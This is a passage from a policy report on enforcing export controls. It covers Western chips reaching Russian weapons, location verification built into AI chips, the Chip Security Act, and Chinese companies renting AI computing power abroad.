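| Intel | At least 31 | Replies took 1 to 14 months, more than two-thirds of them at least 6 months |
| AMD | At least 23 | Replies took 3 to 4 months and included shipment dates and distributors where available |

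Chipmakers' replies to CAR were sometimes useless. When CAR asked Intel about distributors, Intel once referred it to the list on its public website. AMD's answers show that a chipmaker can give considerably more useful information, at least for some products.

In early 2024 BIS gave all four companies customs data to compare with their own sales records. Each found customers in its distribution chain that might be diverting chips to Russia, and took steps to end those sales. AMD then searched again with commercial software and found 11 more. Similar data had been on sale for some time, so the companies could have found at least some of these buyers earlier. None of the four audited all of its distributors' export controls every year.

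### The priority list and Russia's imports

Customs codes can narrow the search, though they don't identify individual chips. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan maintain a Common High Priority List of 50 six-digit customs codes covering goods that Russia's arms makers need. Tier 1, the most sensitive, consists of integrated circuits. Lower tiers include other electronics, bearings, optical parts and machine tools. Governments compiled the list partly from recovered weapons. When CAR checked its sample of components against the list, less than 10% fell outside it, which suggests the list was compiled well.

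KSE Institute, a research center at the Kyiv School of Economics, uses these codes to estimate what Russia buys. According to the Senate staff's summary of its January 2024 study, Russia's monthly imports of battlefield goods averaged $1.04 billion before the new sanctions, fell to $565 million in the first six months afterward, and returned to about the old level in the next six. KSE Institute (2024) put imports in the first ten months of 2023 only 10% below the pre-sanctions level.

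The institute's newer work looks much more encouraging. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) found that Russia's imports of priority-list goods had been down by more than half for an extended period. About three-quarters of these imports now come from China, and direct exports from the sanctioning countries have almost disappeared.

The two results come from different kinds of records. For 2023, researchers could still get fairly complete Russian customs data on individual transactions. Since then, they have had to add up the exports to Russia that other countries report, and those countries have reason to hide such trade. The United Arab Emirates publishes no product-level figures, and Kazakhstan's end in February 2024. Risinger and colleagues compared the two kinds of records and found that the exporting countries' figures were meaningfully lower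 than Russia's, with China and Hong Kong two important sources of the difference. They say their method systematically undercounts evasion.

The 10% decline is therefore probably more accurate for 2023. Imports may well have fallen further since, but it's impossible to tell by how much from figures that omit an unknown part of the trade. The tracker is more useful for following monthly changes in one country's reported exports.

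Before the war, Russia bought most of its Tier 1 goods, which include the most sensitive chips, from the Netherlands. These purchases were about $20 million a month in 2021 but jumped to $63 million that December, which looks like stockpiling. Hong Kong has since become the largest source, but its reported shipments are smaller than the Dutch ones were, and some are probably Western chips resold at a markup.

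### Goods that vanish on the way to Kazakhstan

A rise in exports to one of Russia's neighbors could have an innocent cause, such as economic growth there. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) uses triple differencing to rule out many such causes. It covers monthly exports from the EU and Britain between 2017 and 2023, especially those to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which share a customs union with Russia.

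As an invented example, suppose exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia rise by 60% after the invasion, while exports of the same goods to the rest of the world rise by 10%. Armenia's extra growth is 50 percentage points. Suppose its extra growth for goods not under sanctions is 20 points. A general boom in Armenia would raise both figures, so the remaining 30 points appear to come from the sanctions.

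On this measure, exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by an extra 20% to 45%. The researchers found no such difference before the war. The new routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions.

Much of this trade never reached its declared destination. European goods bound for Kazakhstan often cross Russia by land, so a truck can unload there. The researchers compared export records with the three countries' import records and found that about half of the abnormal exports never appeared as imports. A smuggler using this method needs a plausible address in Kazakhstan but not a reseller there.

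But the route through these three countries replaced only about 10% of the direct exports that Russia lost. China and Turkey replaced more by increasing their sales from around the middle of 2022. The 10% is an average over more than 2,000 kinds of product, from semiconductor media to ski suits. The share was much higher for hundreds of them, and an arms factory may need only a few kinds.

Data from the four American chipmakers show a similar pattern. The companies shipped over 550 times as many chips to Kazakhstan in 2023 as in 2021, nearly 12 times as many to Armenia and 2.4 times as many to Turkey. The Kazakh increase is so large partly because the country had bought very few chips from them before.

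Their exports to China and Hong Kong were far larger but fell over the same period. An analyst looking for sudden increases would have flagged Kazakhstan and missed the places that experts consider Russia's main sources. As Risinger and colleagues point out, the sanctioning countries sell so many of these goods to China that the share resold to Russia doesn't show up in the totals.

Some chips also enter Russia inside other products. Shumlianskyi reports that Chinese companies build flight computers for the new drones to order for Alabuga, the Russian factory that assembles the drones, and that these computers contain Western parts. Russian customs would presumably record such a computer as a Chinese product.

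### When monitoring tightened

The EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023 and of many industrial goods that June. Abnormal exports to the three countries then began to decline, somewhat more for dual-use goods than for others. Missing trade in dual-use goods also fell relative to other goods. The new rules probably helped, but governments were also threatening intermediaries with penalties, so it's hard to separate their effects.

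Pressure on banks seems to have worked faster. In December 2023 the United States authorized secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. These banks usually earn little from such payments and could lose access to dollars. Chupilkin and colleagues had already found much less rerouting of goods whose sellers typically rely on trade finance, which also suggests that banks matter.

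India is the clearest case. During 2023 it exported roughly $1 million to $10 million a month of Tier 3.A goods, such as navigation equipment and simple electronic components, to Russia. By June 2024 monthly exports had risen to $69 million. In July the US Treasury reportedly warned India's banking association about payments for such goods. Exports still rose to $137 million in August, then dropped to $7 million in September.

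A 95% fall in one month is a much larger effect than anything reported for the customer checks on AI chips. Exports kept growing for a month after the warning, so the timing doesn't fit perfectly, but orders already paid for could explain the delay. Some of the trade may have moved to Thailand, whose reported exports of priority goods to Russia reached a record $32 million in February 2025, the last month for which it has published figures. That would replace less than a quarter of India's peak. Some of the rest could have gone through the Emirates or Kazakhstan, where outsiders can't check.

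Sanctioning individual companies has had weaker results. The US Treasury sanctioned Morion, a Russian supplier of timing components for missiles, in October 2024, and the EU followed in February 2025. Hayes found that Morion was still importing through a company in China that the United States had sanctioned but the EU had not.

Routes can also reopen. Exports of some priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia rose in 2025, according to IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting*. American enforcement had weakened by then. The Justice Department disbanded its Russia sanctions task force in February 2025, and BIS has imposed only six corporate penalties over exports to Russia since January 2025, totaling $5.6 million, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). The Entity List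 went more than a year without additions until late November 2026. So the parts may have reached the Geran-4 more because of a lack of punishment than a lack of information, since investigators in Ukraine were supplying plenty of information.

### Higher prices

Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology*, compared what Russia pays China for priority goods with what other importers pay and with the world price, and found that Russia pays a growing premium.

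Price increases affect how to read the import totals, which measure spending rather than the number of chips. If spending is 10% lower than before and prices are 50% higher, Russia is getting 40% fewer goods (0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6). If prices have doubled, it is getting 55% fewer. A study that reports only values can therefore make the controls look much weaker than they are. But if the average price has risen because Russia has started buying better parts, this calculation can make the controls look more effective than they are.

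A higher price won't necessarily reduce weapons production, though. If the 98 foreign parts in a drone cost $10 each on average, doubling their price adds about $1,000 to a weapon that probably costs tens of thousands, which Russia can afford. The premium matters more for machine tools and other expensive equipment, or if it reflects shortages that Russia can't overcome by paying more.

### Did the controls fail?

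Some argue that a few months' delay and higher costs are minor inconveniences to a government at war, and they point to Russia's weapons production. Russia's arms industry grew after the sanctions, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Sustaining War Machine Despite Western Sanctions* notes, citing the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Ukrainian sources cited in h.ua's *Росія повернулася до американських мікрочипів у виробництві ракет* (2026) estimate that Russia can build more than 200 missiles a month, including 110 ballistic ones.

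The opposite view is that Russia would have built more or better weapons if it could have bought chips freely. The Ukrainian sources also report that Russian factories tried to replace American chips in missiles with domestic ones in 2025, found the quality too low and switched back in 2026. That suggests the chips are worth controlling, but also that Russia could get them in quantity when it needed to. Militarnyi's *Russia Replaces Dutch Components in Shaheds with Chinese and Taiwanese Ones* cites a cautious claim that Iskander missiles have become significantly less accurate, along with Russian complaints about component quality. Ukraine has an interest in saying this, and outsiders can't easily check it.

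Russia has fired Kh-101 cruise missiles very soon after making them. Conflict Armament Research's *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks* interprets this as a likely sign of strain in production and component supply, but the short gap could equally mean that Russia had used up its stock and was firing missiles as fast as a well-supplied factory could make them.

Production figures alone can't settle the disagreement, because Russia also raised military spending enormously. Output could have grown *and* been well below what it would have been without controls. More specific measurements would help:

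| Measurement | Result if the controls do little | Result if they impose real costs |
|---|---|---|
| Price and quantity of the same part, for Russia and for other buyers | Small premium, steady quantity | Large premium, falling quantity |
| Time from a part's date code to the weapon's assembly | About the same for Western and Chinese parts | Much longer for Western parts |
| Weapons built compared with factory capacity | Factories run at capacity | Production stops for lack of parts |
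| Failures and accuracy, before and after a part is replaced | No change | Worse with the substitute |

Factory stoppages are visible mostly to Russian managers and foreign intelligence agencies. The delay between a part's manufacture and its use in a weapon is much easier to measure, because investigators in Ukraine already record date codes on components and production marks on some missiles. They would need to publish the delay for every dated part, since the newest parts reflect only the fastest supply route. Comparing Western and Chinese parts in the same weapons would remove delays unrelated to the controls, such as time spent in a Russian warehouse. If the gap between the Western and Chinese delays widened after a measure like the warning to Indian banks, that would be good evidence that the measure had slowed supply rather than just moving it to another country.

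## Location checks built into the chips

An advanced AI chip is easier to trace than the parts in a Russian drone, because it contains a secret key, usually has a network connection and tends to stay in one data center for years. Location verification uses the key and the connection to estimate where the chip is running, without a site visit.

### Timing a reply

Avellar and Grunewald think one version, delay-based verification, could begin within about a year. It uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. Suppose the Malaysian cloud company has installed its server and there is a landmark in Kuala Lumpur.

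1. The landmark sends one of the chips a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key, as in the cryptographic check that an inspector can make on site, and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. Software multiplies half of the elapsed time by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

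Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second. If the chip's reply reaches Kuala Lumpur 8 milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip is at most 800 km away. Radio signals are about 50% faster, so a cautious official might use a limit of 1,200 km. The nearest Chinese city, Sanya, is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip can't be in China under either limit.

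The random number prevents anyone from preparing a reply in advance. The signature prevents a different device from replying for the chip, as long as nobody has copied the key. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying a reply, but can't make a signal travel faster.

A slow reply is much harder to interpret, because the chip might be in China, the network might be busy, or the cable might take a long detour. One fast, correctly signed reply is enough to rule out a distant location, so the landmark can repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply.

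The signature also identifies the individual chip, so BIS could use a register of serial numbers and licenses to tell a licensed H200 in Shenzhen from one re-exported from Malaysia.

### The distance that slack can hide

If a site is too far from any landmark, the simple test can't rule out that the chip has been moved across a nearby border. A tighter test compares each reply time with the normal times from the approved site. Those times vary even when the chip hasn't moved, so the test has to allow some slack. A smuggler could exploit this by running the chip elsewhere and routing its messages through the approved site, if the added delay is small enough to stay within the limit.

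If T is the longest reply time the test accepts and Tmin is the fastest honest reply, the distance that someone can hide is

d = c(T − Tmin)/2

where c is the speed of the signal in fiber. The formula divides by two because the extra distance delays both the question and the reply. Suppose the fastest honest reply takes 5 milliseconds and the limit is 6. The slack is 1 millisecond, so the hidden distance is 200,000 × 0.001 ÷ 2 = 100 km. With 2.6 milliseconds of slack, it is 260 km.

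Even 15 milliseconds of slack would be good enough in Kuala Lumpur, because it would hide only 1,500 km. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a test there with 2.6 milliseconds of slack could accept replies from a chip in China. The method is therefore much easier to use in Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia than in northern Vietnam.

The formula gives only an estimate. It assumes that messages sent through the approved site are as quick as the fastest honest ones, which is faster than a smuggler could usually manage. But T and Tmin come from a limited number of measurements, so the real fastest reply may be faster than any the testers recorded.

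### Servers in boxes

Delay-based verification works only when a chip has power, cooling and a network connection. A server in a crate has none of these, so the method can't locate it at a port, on a plane or in a reseller's warehouse. The trackers that US agents hide in shipments can report their location in transit, but agents use them only on shipments they already suspect.

A smuggler can also keep the chip offline after it reaches China, or block its replies. The main sign of diversion would therefore be a chip that never replies or stops replying. To use that sign, officials would need to know which chips should be replying and set a deadline for the first reply. Without a deadline, the owner could say that the servers were still in storage.

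Such a deadline could have helped in the Super Micro case. If Super Micro had required Company-1 to connect its servers within 60 days of delivery, most of the $510 million of servers allegedly diverted in spring 2025 would have been overdue by mid-July, shortly before Super Micro's audit that August. The replica servers could carry the right labels, but they couldn't have signed a reply because they had no keys. The missing replies would have given Super Micro a strong reason to stop selling to Company-1 in July, the month when one of the defendants allegedly asked for an order for 256 more servers, though they would not have brought back the chips already diverted.

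Under the same deadline, Megaspeed would have had to connect the roughly 50,000 GPUs that Nvidia did not find installed, or explain why they were not connected.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delay-based checks as a continuous first test, followed by a video or site inspection when something looks wrong. A few inspectors could then concentrate on sites with missing replies. Companies would still have to report failed chips promptly, or inspectors would waste visits on them.

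### What the tests have measured

A prototype location check already exists for the Nvidia H100, which matters because the chip is widely used and can already prove its identity with a signature. If the method works on existing hardware, a firmware update (new low-level software for the chip) could add it without a redesign. But a full system would also need a network of landmark servers covering many countries, and a test on a cooperative operator's machine can't show how well the check would work against an owner trying to defeat it.

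Nvidia has gone further toward a commercial product. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets data center operators monitor their chips' performance across sites. The software can indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an *MIT Technology Review* article. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. Tom's Hardware reports that the software gives a rough location for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

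Nvidia built Fleet Intelligence for owners who want to know where their chips are. Customers choose whether to install it and can disable or remove it later. It could help an honest cloud company notice a theft, but a smuggler would not install it. It would be more useful against diversion if Nvidia or BIS made it a condition of sale, because removing it would then be a violation in itself.

Google's parent, Alphabet, may already do something similar. Two sources told Reuters that it tracks its Tensor AI chips across its data centers to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Tracking is easier for Alphabet than for a company that sells its chips, because Alphabet owns both the chips and the data centers.

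*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study from Texas A&M University, presents the most detailed recent design. It puts a 5G radio in the same package as the AI chip. The radio connects to a small private cell at each approved site, which a licensed phone company would run. The design addresses a weakness of internet-based checks, where each reply passes through the owner's operating system, drivers and network card and then the public internet. Every step adds a variable delay, which makes the check less precise.

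Ordinary 5G was poorly suited to checking location. Devices have to wait for scheduled moments to transmit, so honest replies took about 27 to 57 milliseconds in the simulation, while a 750 km relay through fiber added less than 1 millisecond to the median reply time. With a low-latency type of 5G, the gap between the fastest honest reply and the slowest normally accepted one fell to 2.60 milliseconds. The system then rejected every reply relayed over 300 km, compared with 2,000 km for ordinary 5G.

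The researchers set the time limit so that 99.9% of honest replies would meet it. Even so, if a site with 10,000 chips tested each one every hour, about 240 honest replies would fail every day. The researchers therefore flag a chip only if at least 9 of its last 1,000 replies fail. If failures are independent, an honest chip has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching that number in any given 1,000 replies. Real failures often aren't independent, because a broken cable or faulty radio affects many chips at once, so officials would need to distinguish outages from smuggling.

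Rajaraman and colleagues tested the design only in simulation, using one device on a cell with no other traffic, whereas a real cell might serve thousands of chips. The design includes a comparison with the phone company's records, which is meant to catch an imitation of an approved cell, but they did not simulate it. Some results could improve in a real system, since the simulator lacked a feature that would remove most of the remaining delay. But the design assumes that nobody can tamper with the chip package, which is a demanding assumption if the owner has a laboratory and plenty of time.

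A location check that needs new hardware would take years to have much effect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that another mechanism needing new hardware, which would count a chip's computations, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and then four more years to become widespread. Ansari argues that governments should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of hardware that nobody can break. That standard seems sensible, because a capable government could probably defeat the protection on one chip but would find it much harder to do so on thousands without leaving a trace.

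### What it would cost

The firmware for the internet-based version is estimated to cost under $1 million, and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. $12.5 million is about a tenth of BIS's enforcement budget for fiscal 2026 and would buy about 55 AI servers at the price in the failed order by Zheng's group.

These figures don't include the cost of staff to investigate missing replies, or the cost to data centers of allowing the connection. Some operators keep their AI servers off the public internet for security and would need a secure link or another kind of check. Even if the full cost were several times higher, it would be small compared with the value of the chips, so cost is a weak objection to the firmware version. It is a stronger objection to 5G CATS, which would need a radio in every chip package and a private cell at every site.

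### The Chip Security Act

The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act, which Republican Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025 with Democrat Bill Foster among the cosponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

The act is now part of the annual defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), whose text House Republicans released on December 8, 2026. According to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026), the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. It also includes the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment,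 and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

The bill was not yet law on December 9, but Congress was expected to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Support had grown after lawmakers asked Huang at a hearing the week before whether he had knowingly helped to divert chips to China. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House got a similar chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the annual defense bill.

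News reports often describe the Chip Security Act as a tracking mandate, but it gives the Commerce Secretary a choice. Huizenga set out the options in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version he offered for the defense bill in June. Exported AI chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The examples include:

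- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
- regular statements from an American-headquartered company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for;
- location checks through a trusted landmark server.

The Secretary could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. Large American cloud companies might only have to sign statements, while a new company in Malaysia might need location checks. That would put most of the burden on riskier buyers. But the Secretary could rely entirely on audits and statements, and then the act would add little to the checks that smugglers already evade.

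The bill would now also give the department more time. The blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original bill with the version the committee passed in March, which has longer deadlines. The June amendment kept those deadlines, though the final law could differ.

| Step | Original bill, May 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Require basic security mechanisms | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
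| Report suspected diversion or tampering | Required within 180 days | Optional part of a rule due within one year |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Stronger mechanisms | Required if judged appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

If the June deadlines stay in the bill and the president signs it in December 2026, the department would have to report to Congress on its choices by July 2027 and propose rules by September. The basic requirement would apply by December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030, and by then Nvidia will probably have released several new generations of chips.

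The change to reporting could matter more than the delay. The March version said the final rule must require reports to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. The June version says the rule "may include" that requirement. Missing replies are the main evidence a location check would produce about smuggled chips, so without reports BIS might never learn of them.

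Keeping a register of chips is also optional. The June text lets the Secretary record the location and current end user of each exported chip, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in its design, sale or transport. Rehman argues that the register should be mandatory, and there is a good case for this because checks using landmark servers would depend on it as much as inspections do.

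The requirement would also have gaps. It applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it wouldn't reach chips already installed abroad unless they changed hands. It also excludes products not designed or marketed for AI data centers. In October 2026, officials arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Singapore. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, the servers contained RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 gaming chips as well as A100s and H100s. The requirement would probably exclude the gaming chips.

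### Whether the industry can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the act in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster gives a different account of Nvidia's view. He told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that the company's representatives had privately agreed the measures were technically possible. According to Newsroom America, he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

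Foster's recollection is unconfirmed, and as a cosponsor he wants the bill to pass. But he has relevant experience as a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. He had earlier told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

Fleet Intelligence is better evidence than the private conversations, because it shows that Nvidia can tell which country a willing customer's chip is running in. The association is still right that nobody has tested such checks on a large scale against owners who want to evade them. A country-level check on data center chips looks feasible, but it hasn't been shown to reliably detect evasion by a determined government. The June amendment partly answers the association's objection, because it limits the basic requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate"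 when the act becomes law and doesn't mandate location checks that need hardware changes.

Companies also worry that buyers will choose foreign chips without such checks. The amendment would let the Secretary waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, conflicted with national security and left a problem with foreign chips that other export powers couldn't solve. The Secretary would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed numerical analysis. Ordinary complaints about lost sales probably wouldn't meet these conditions.

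### Back doors and kill switches

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips could contain tracking functions or back doors, which are hidden ways around a system's normal security. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. It warned American lawmakers against requiring such features, arguing that hackers could exploit them. It said that a "good" secret back door does not exist (Taipei Times, 2025). That same week, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, confirmed that the United States was discussing software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking.

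China has an interest in opposing checks that would expose smuggled chips. In July 2026 it denounced the move to put the three chip measures into the defense bill, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). But any government might reasonably object to foreign equipment in its data centers that reports to a rival power, and American officials would probably object to Chinese chips that did the same.

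A location check doesn't have to be a back door. The manufacturer can announce it, and it doesn't need to let outsiders control the chip. The chip only has to sign a random number, which reveals its identity and approximate location but nothing about the owner's data. Nvidia's security concern still applies to the firmware, since any added code can contain mistakes that an attacker might exploit. Nvidia could reduce that risk by publishing the code and paying outside researchers to look for flaws.

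Foreign buyers may doubt that the checks will stop at location. The 5G CATS design goes further by giving the chip short-lived permission to compute each time it passes a test. The chip stops working if that permission expires before it is renewed. Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that he plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a verified license before it could connect. Such controls could make a smuggled chip useless, which no other form of monitoring can do, but they would also give the United States power over chips that other countries had bought lawfully.

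To reassure buyers, the June amendment states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a mechanism that ties a chip to a particular area, or any other limit on how the chip works. This is weaker than a prohibition, because the Secretary might still be able to require such features under another law. A clear ban in the act on requiring them would make location checks easier to accept in countries such as Malaysia, where operators would have to keep the chips connected for the checks to work.

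## Computing power rented abroad

A location check can confirm that a server is still in Kuala Lumpur, but not who is using it. A company in Beijing can rent the server over the internet, send it data, train an AI model on it and download the result. Because the chips never move, the invoice, the air waybill, the inventory log and the chip's signed reply can all be accurate, and even perfect monitoring of shipments would not detect the rental. Nvidia could have found every one of Megaspeed's GPUs in place and still not known who was using them.

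Until November 2026, there was usually no violation to report either. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that the EAR do not cover supplying computing capacity through a cloud service, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that needed a license to buy an H100 could therefore rent thousands of them without one.

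### What Chinese companies have rented

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with a suitcase containing 15 hard drives of data for training an AI model. A customs officer who opened the suitcases would have found ordinary hard drives. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center, and the engineers later flew home with the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds.

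The employer had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. As checks there tightened, the data center asked for a Malaysian customer, so the employer registered a Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors and an offshore shell company as its parent. The rental was apparently lawful, but the employer still hid its role with the kind of front company that smugglers use.

Larger companies have rented much more. In December 2025, the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. The think tank also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that many Chinese customers there have reserved capacity for five to seven years. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have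 sought restricted American technology through foreign clouds. A smaller firm, INF Tech, rented 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

US officials were still working out the extent of these rentals in the summer of 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a review that began after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Three unnamed people told Reuters that, by November, Chinese companies were asking foreign data centers to reserve capacity before the US government acted, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

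### How much China rents

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much US computing power China rents through the cloud. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

The upper figure starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American chip companies sold from 2022 through 2025. King subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which leaves 16 million, and then the capacity that leading American AI companies use, which leaves about 11 million. Sorting out the remaining buyers lowers the total to 9 million. China could have reached this figure only by renting all the capacity available.

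The lower figure is the total from deals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true number is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. The figure could be too low because companies do not have to announce leases, or too high for any given month if some of the reported capacity was not yet running. Even so, it is nearly five times CNAS's central estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024.

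Other estimates are similar. Analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated about 1 million in a simulation that King cites. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also estimated 1 million for 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews (2026). It made that forecast before the November rule.

The estimates differ more on how much renting adds to the computing power China has at home. King calculates that 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would increase China's computing power by over 60%, which implies that China has about 1.1 million of its own. The Institute for Progress puts China's total at 4.6 million, including 1 million rented, so renting adds only about 28%. The estimates disagree mainly on the number of chips inside China, which is also hard to count.

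ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* suggests a way to check such figures. One writer counted the chips China could have obtained by every route. Another, Nick Corvino, worked backward from the computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. They compared results only after both had finished, and each had arrived at about 2.8 million. Subtracting the chips inside China from the total its companies need could give an estimate of what they rent. But ChinaTalk acknowledges that the demand estimate involves a lot of guessing, and that both estimates could be wrong by similar amounts.

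A cloud company could replace much of this guesswork by searching its own accounts. As far as King knows, providers that track the figure do not share it with the US government.

### The threshold in section 744.24

The November 2026 rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. It requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the sender knows they will go to a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places also count. The data center can be in any country, and the separate five-country rule's exemption for American companies does not apply. BIS reviews applications case by case. Stan reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, though BIS must administer it.

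"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the sum of the ratings of the chips involved. A chip's rating is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the bit length of the numbers it processes. BIS uses the bit length that gives the highest result. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its rating is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. BIS doesn't count the doubled speed Nvidia also advertises, which depends on skipping zeros in the data.

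The threshold is therefore 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832, or about 758 H100s, which would fill 95 eight-chip servers. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) uses nearly the same rating, equating a TPP of 790 million with roughly 50,000 H100s, or 15,800 each. A B200 is rated at about 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the threshold.

| Rental | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
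|---|---|---|
| The engineers' 300 servers, if they held H100s | 38 million | 3 |
| INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips, at the B200's rating | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent's 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |

The limit is low enough to catch every deal in the table, but it still allows some serious work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the H100's computing speed but slower connections. On 758 H100s, that would take about five months. Today's leading models need far more computing power, but TPP measures speed, not total work, so a customer just below the limit can keep using the chips for as long as it likes.

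A customer could also split its order among several providers. The rule counts "linked data centers" together, a term Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This should stop a provider from dividing one large cluster on paper, but it probably wouldn't stop a Chinese company from renting 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers. Training one large model across them would be slow and awkward, but running finished models for users would be fairly easy, because each site can answer requests separately.

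### Changes of use, exceptions and the deadline

BIS also requires a license when the use of the chips changes after export. Otherwise, a data center could buy chips for local customers and rent them to Chinese customers the following month. The data center's owner or operator can be responsible for getting the license, even if it took no part in the original export. Providers also can't rely on the EAR's usual allowance for foreign products that contain only a small share of American content, so putting the chips in a foreign-made server doesn't remove the license requirement.

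The control appears not to cover chips inside the United States, because renting them out involves no export and BIS describes it as a restriction on overseas data centers. The Remote Access Security Act would treat some remote access as an export in itself. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November.

"Commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, need no license because BIS reasons that they don't pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can train a language model, and some companies do both. The Carnegie Endowment names two companies as training language models in Southeast Asia, Alibaba, which runs online shops, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The exception depends on what the chips are doing, which can change overnight without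 a new contract or delivery.

Data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which would hurt a provider that needs new chips every year or two more than one that plans to keep using its existing chips. Some may also challenge BIS's reading of the law. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. The 90-day period seems to cover only services already under way, so a reservation that a Chinese company made in the rush of early November may not qualify.

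### Records that would reveal a breach

The evidence about rentals is in business records that customs officers never see.

| Record | What it can show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Rental contract | The named customer, reserved capacity and length of the lease | Provider and customer |
| Ownership records | Whether the ultimate parent is Chinese | Customer and company registries; the provider if it asks |
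| Bills and payments | Who pays, and roughly how much capacity they use | Provider, customer and their banks |
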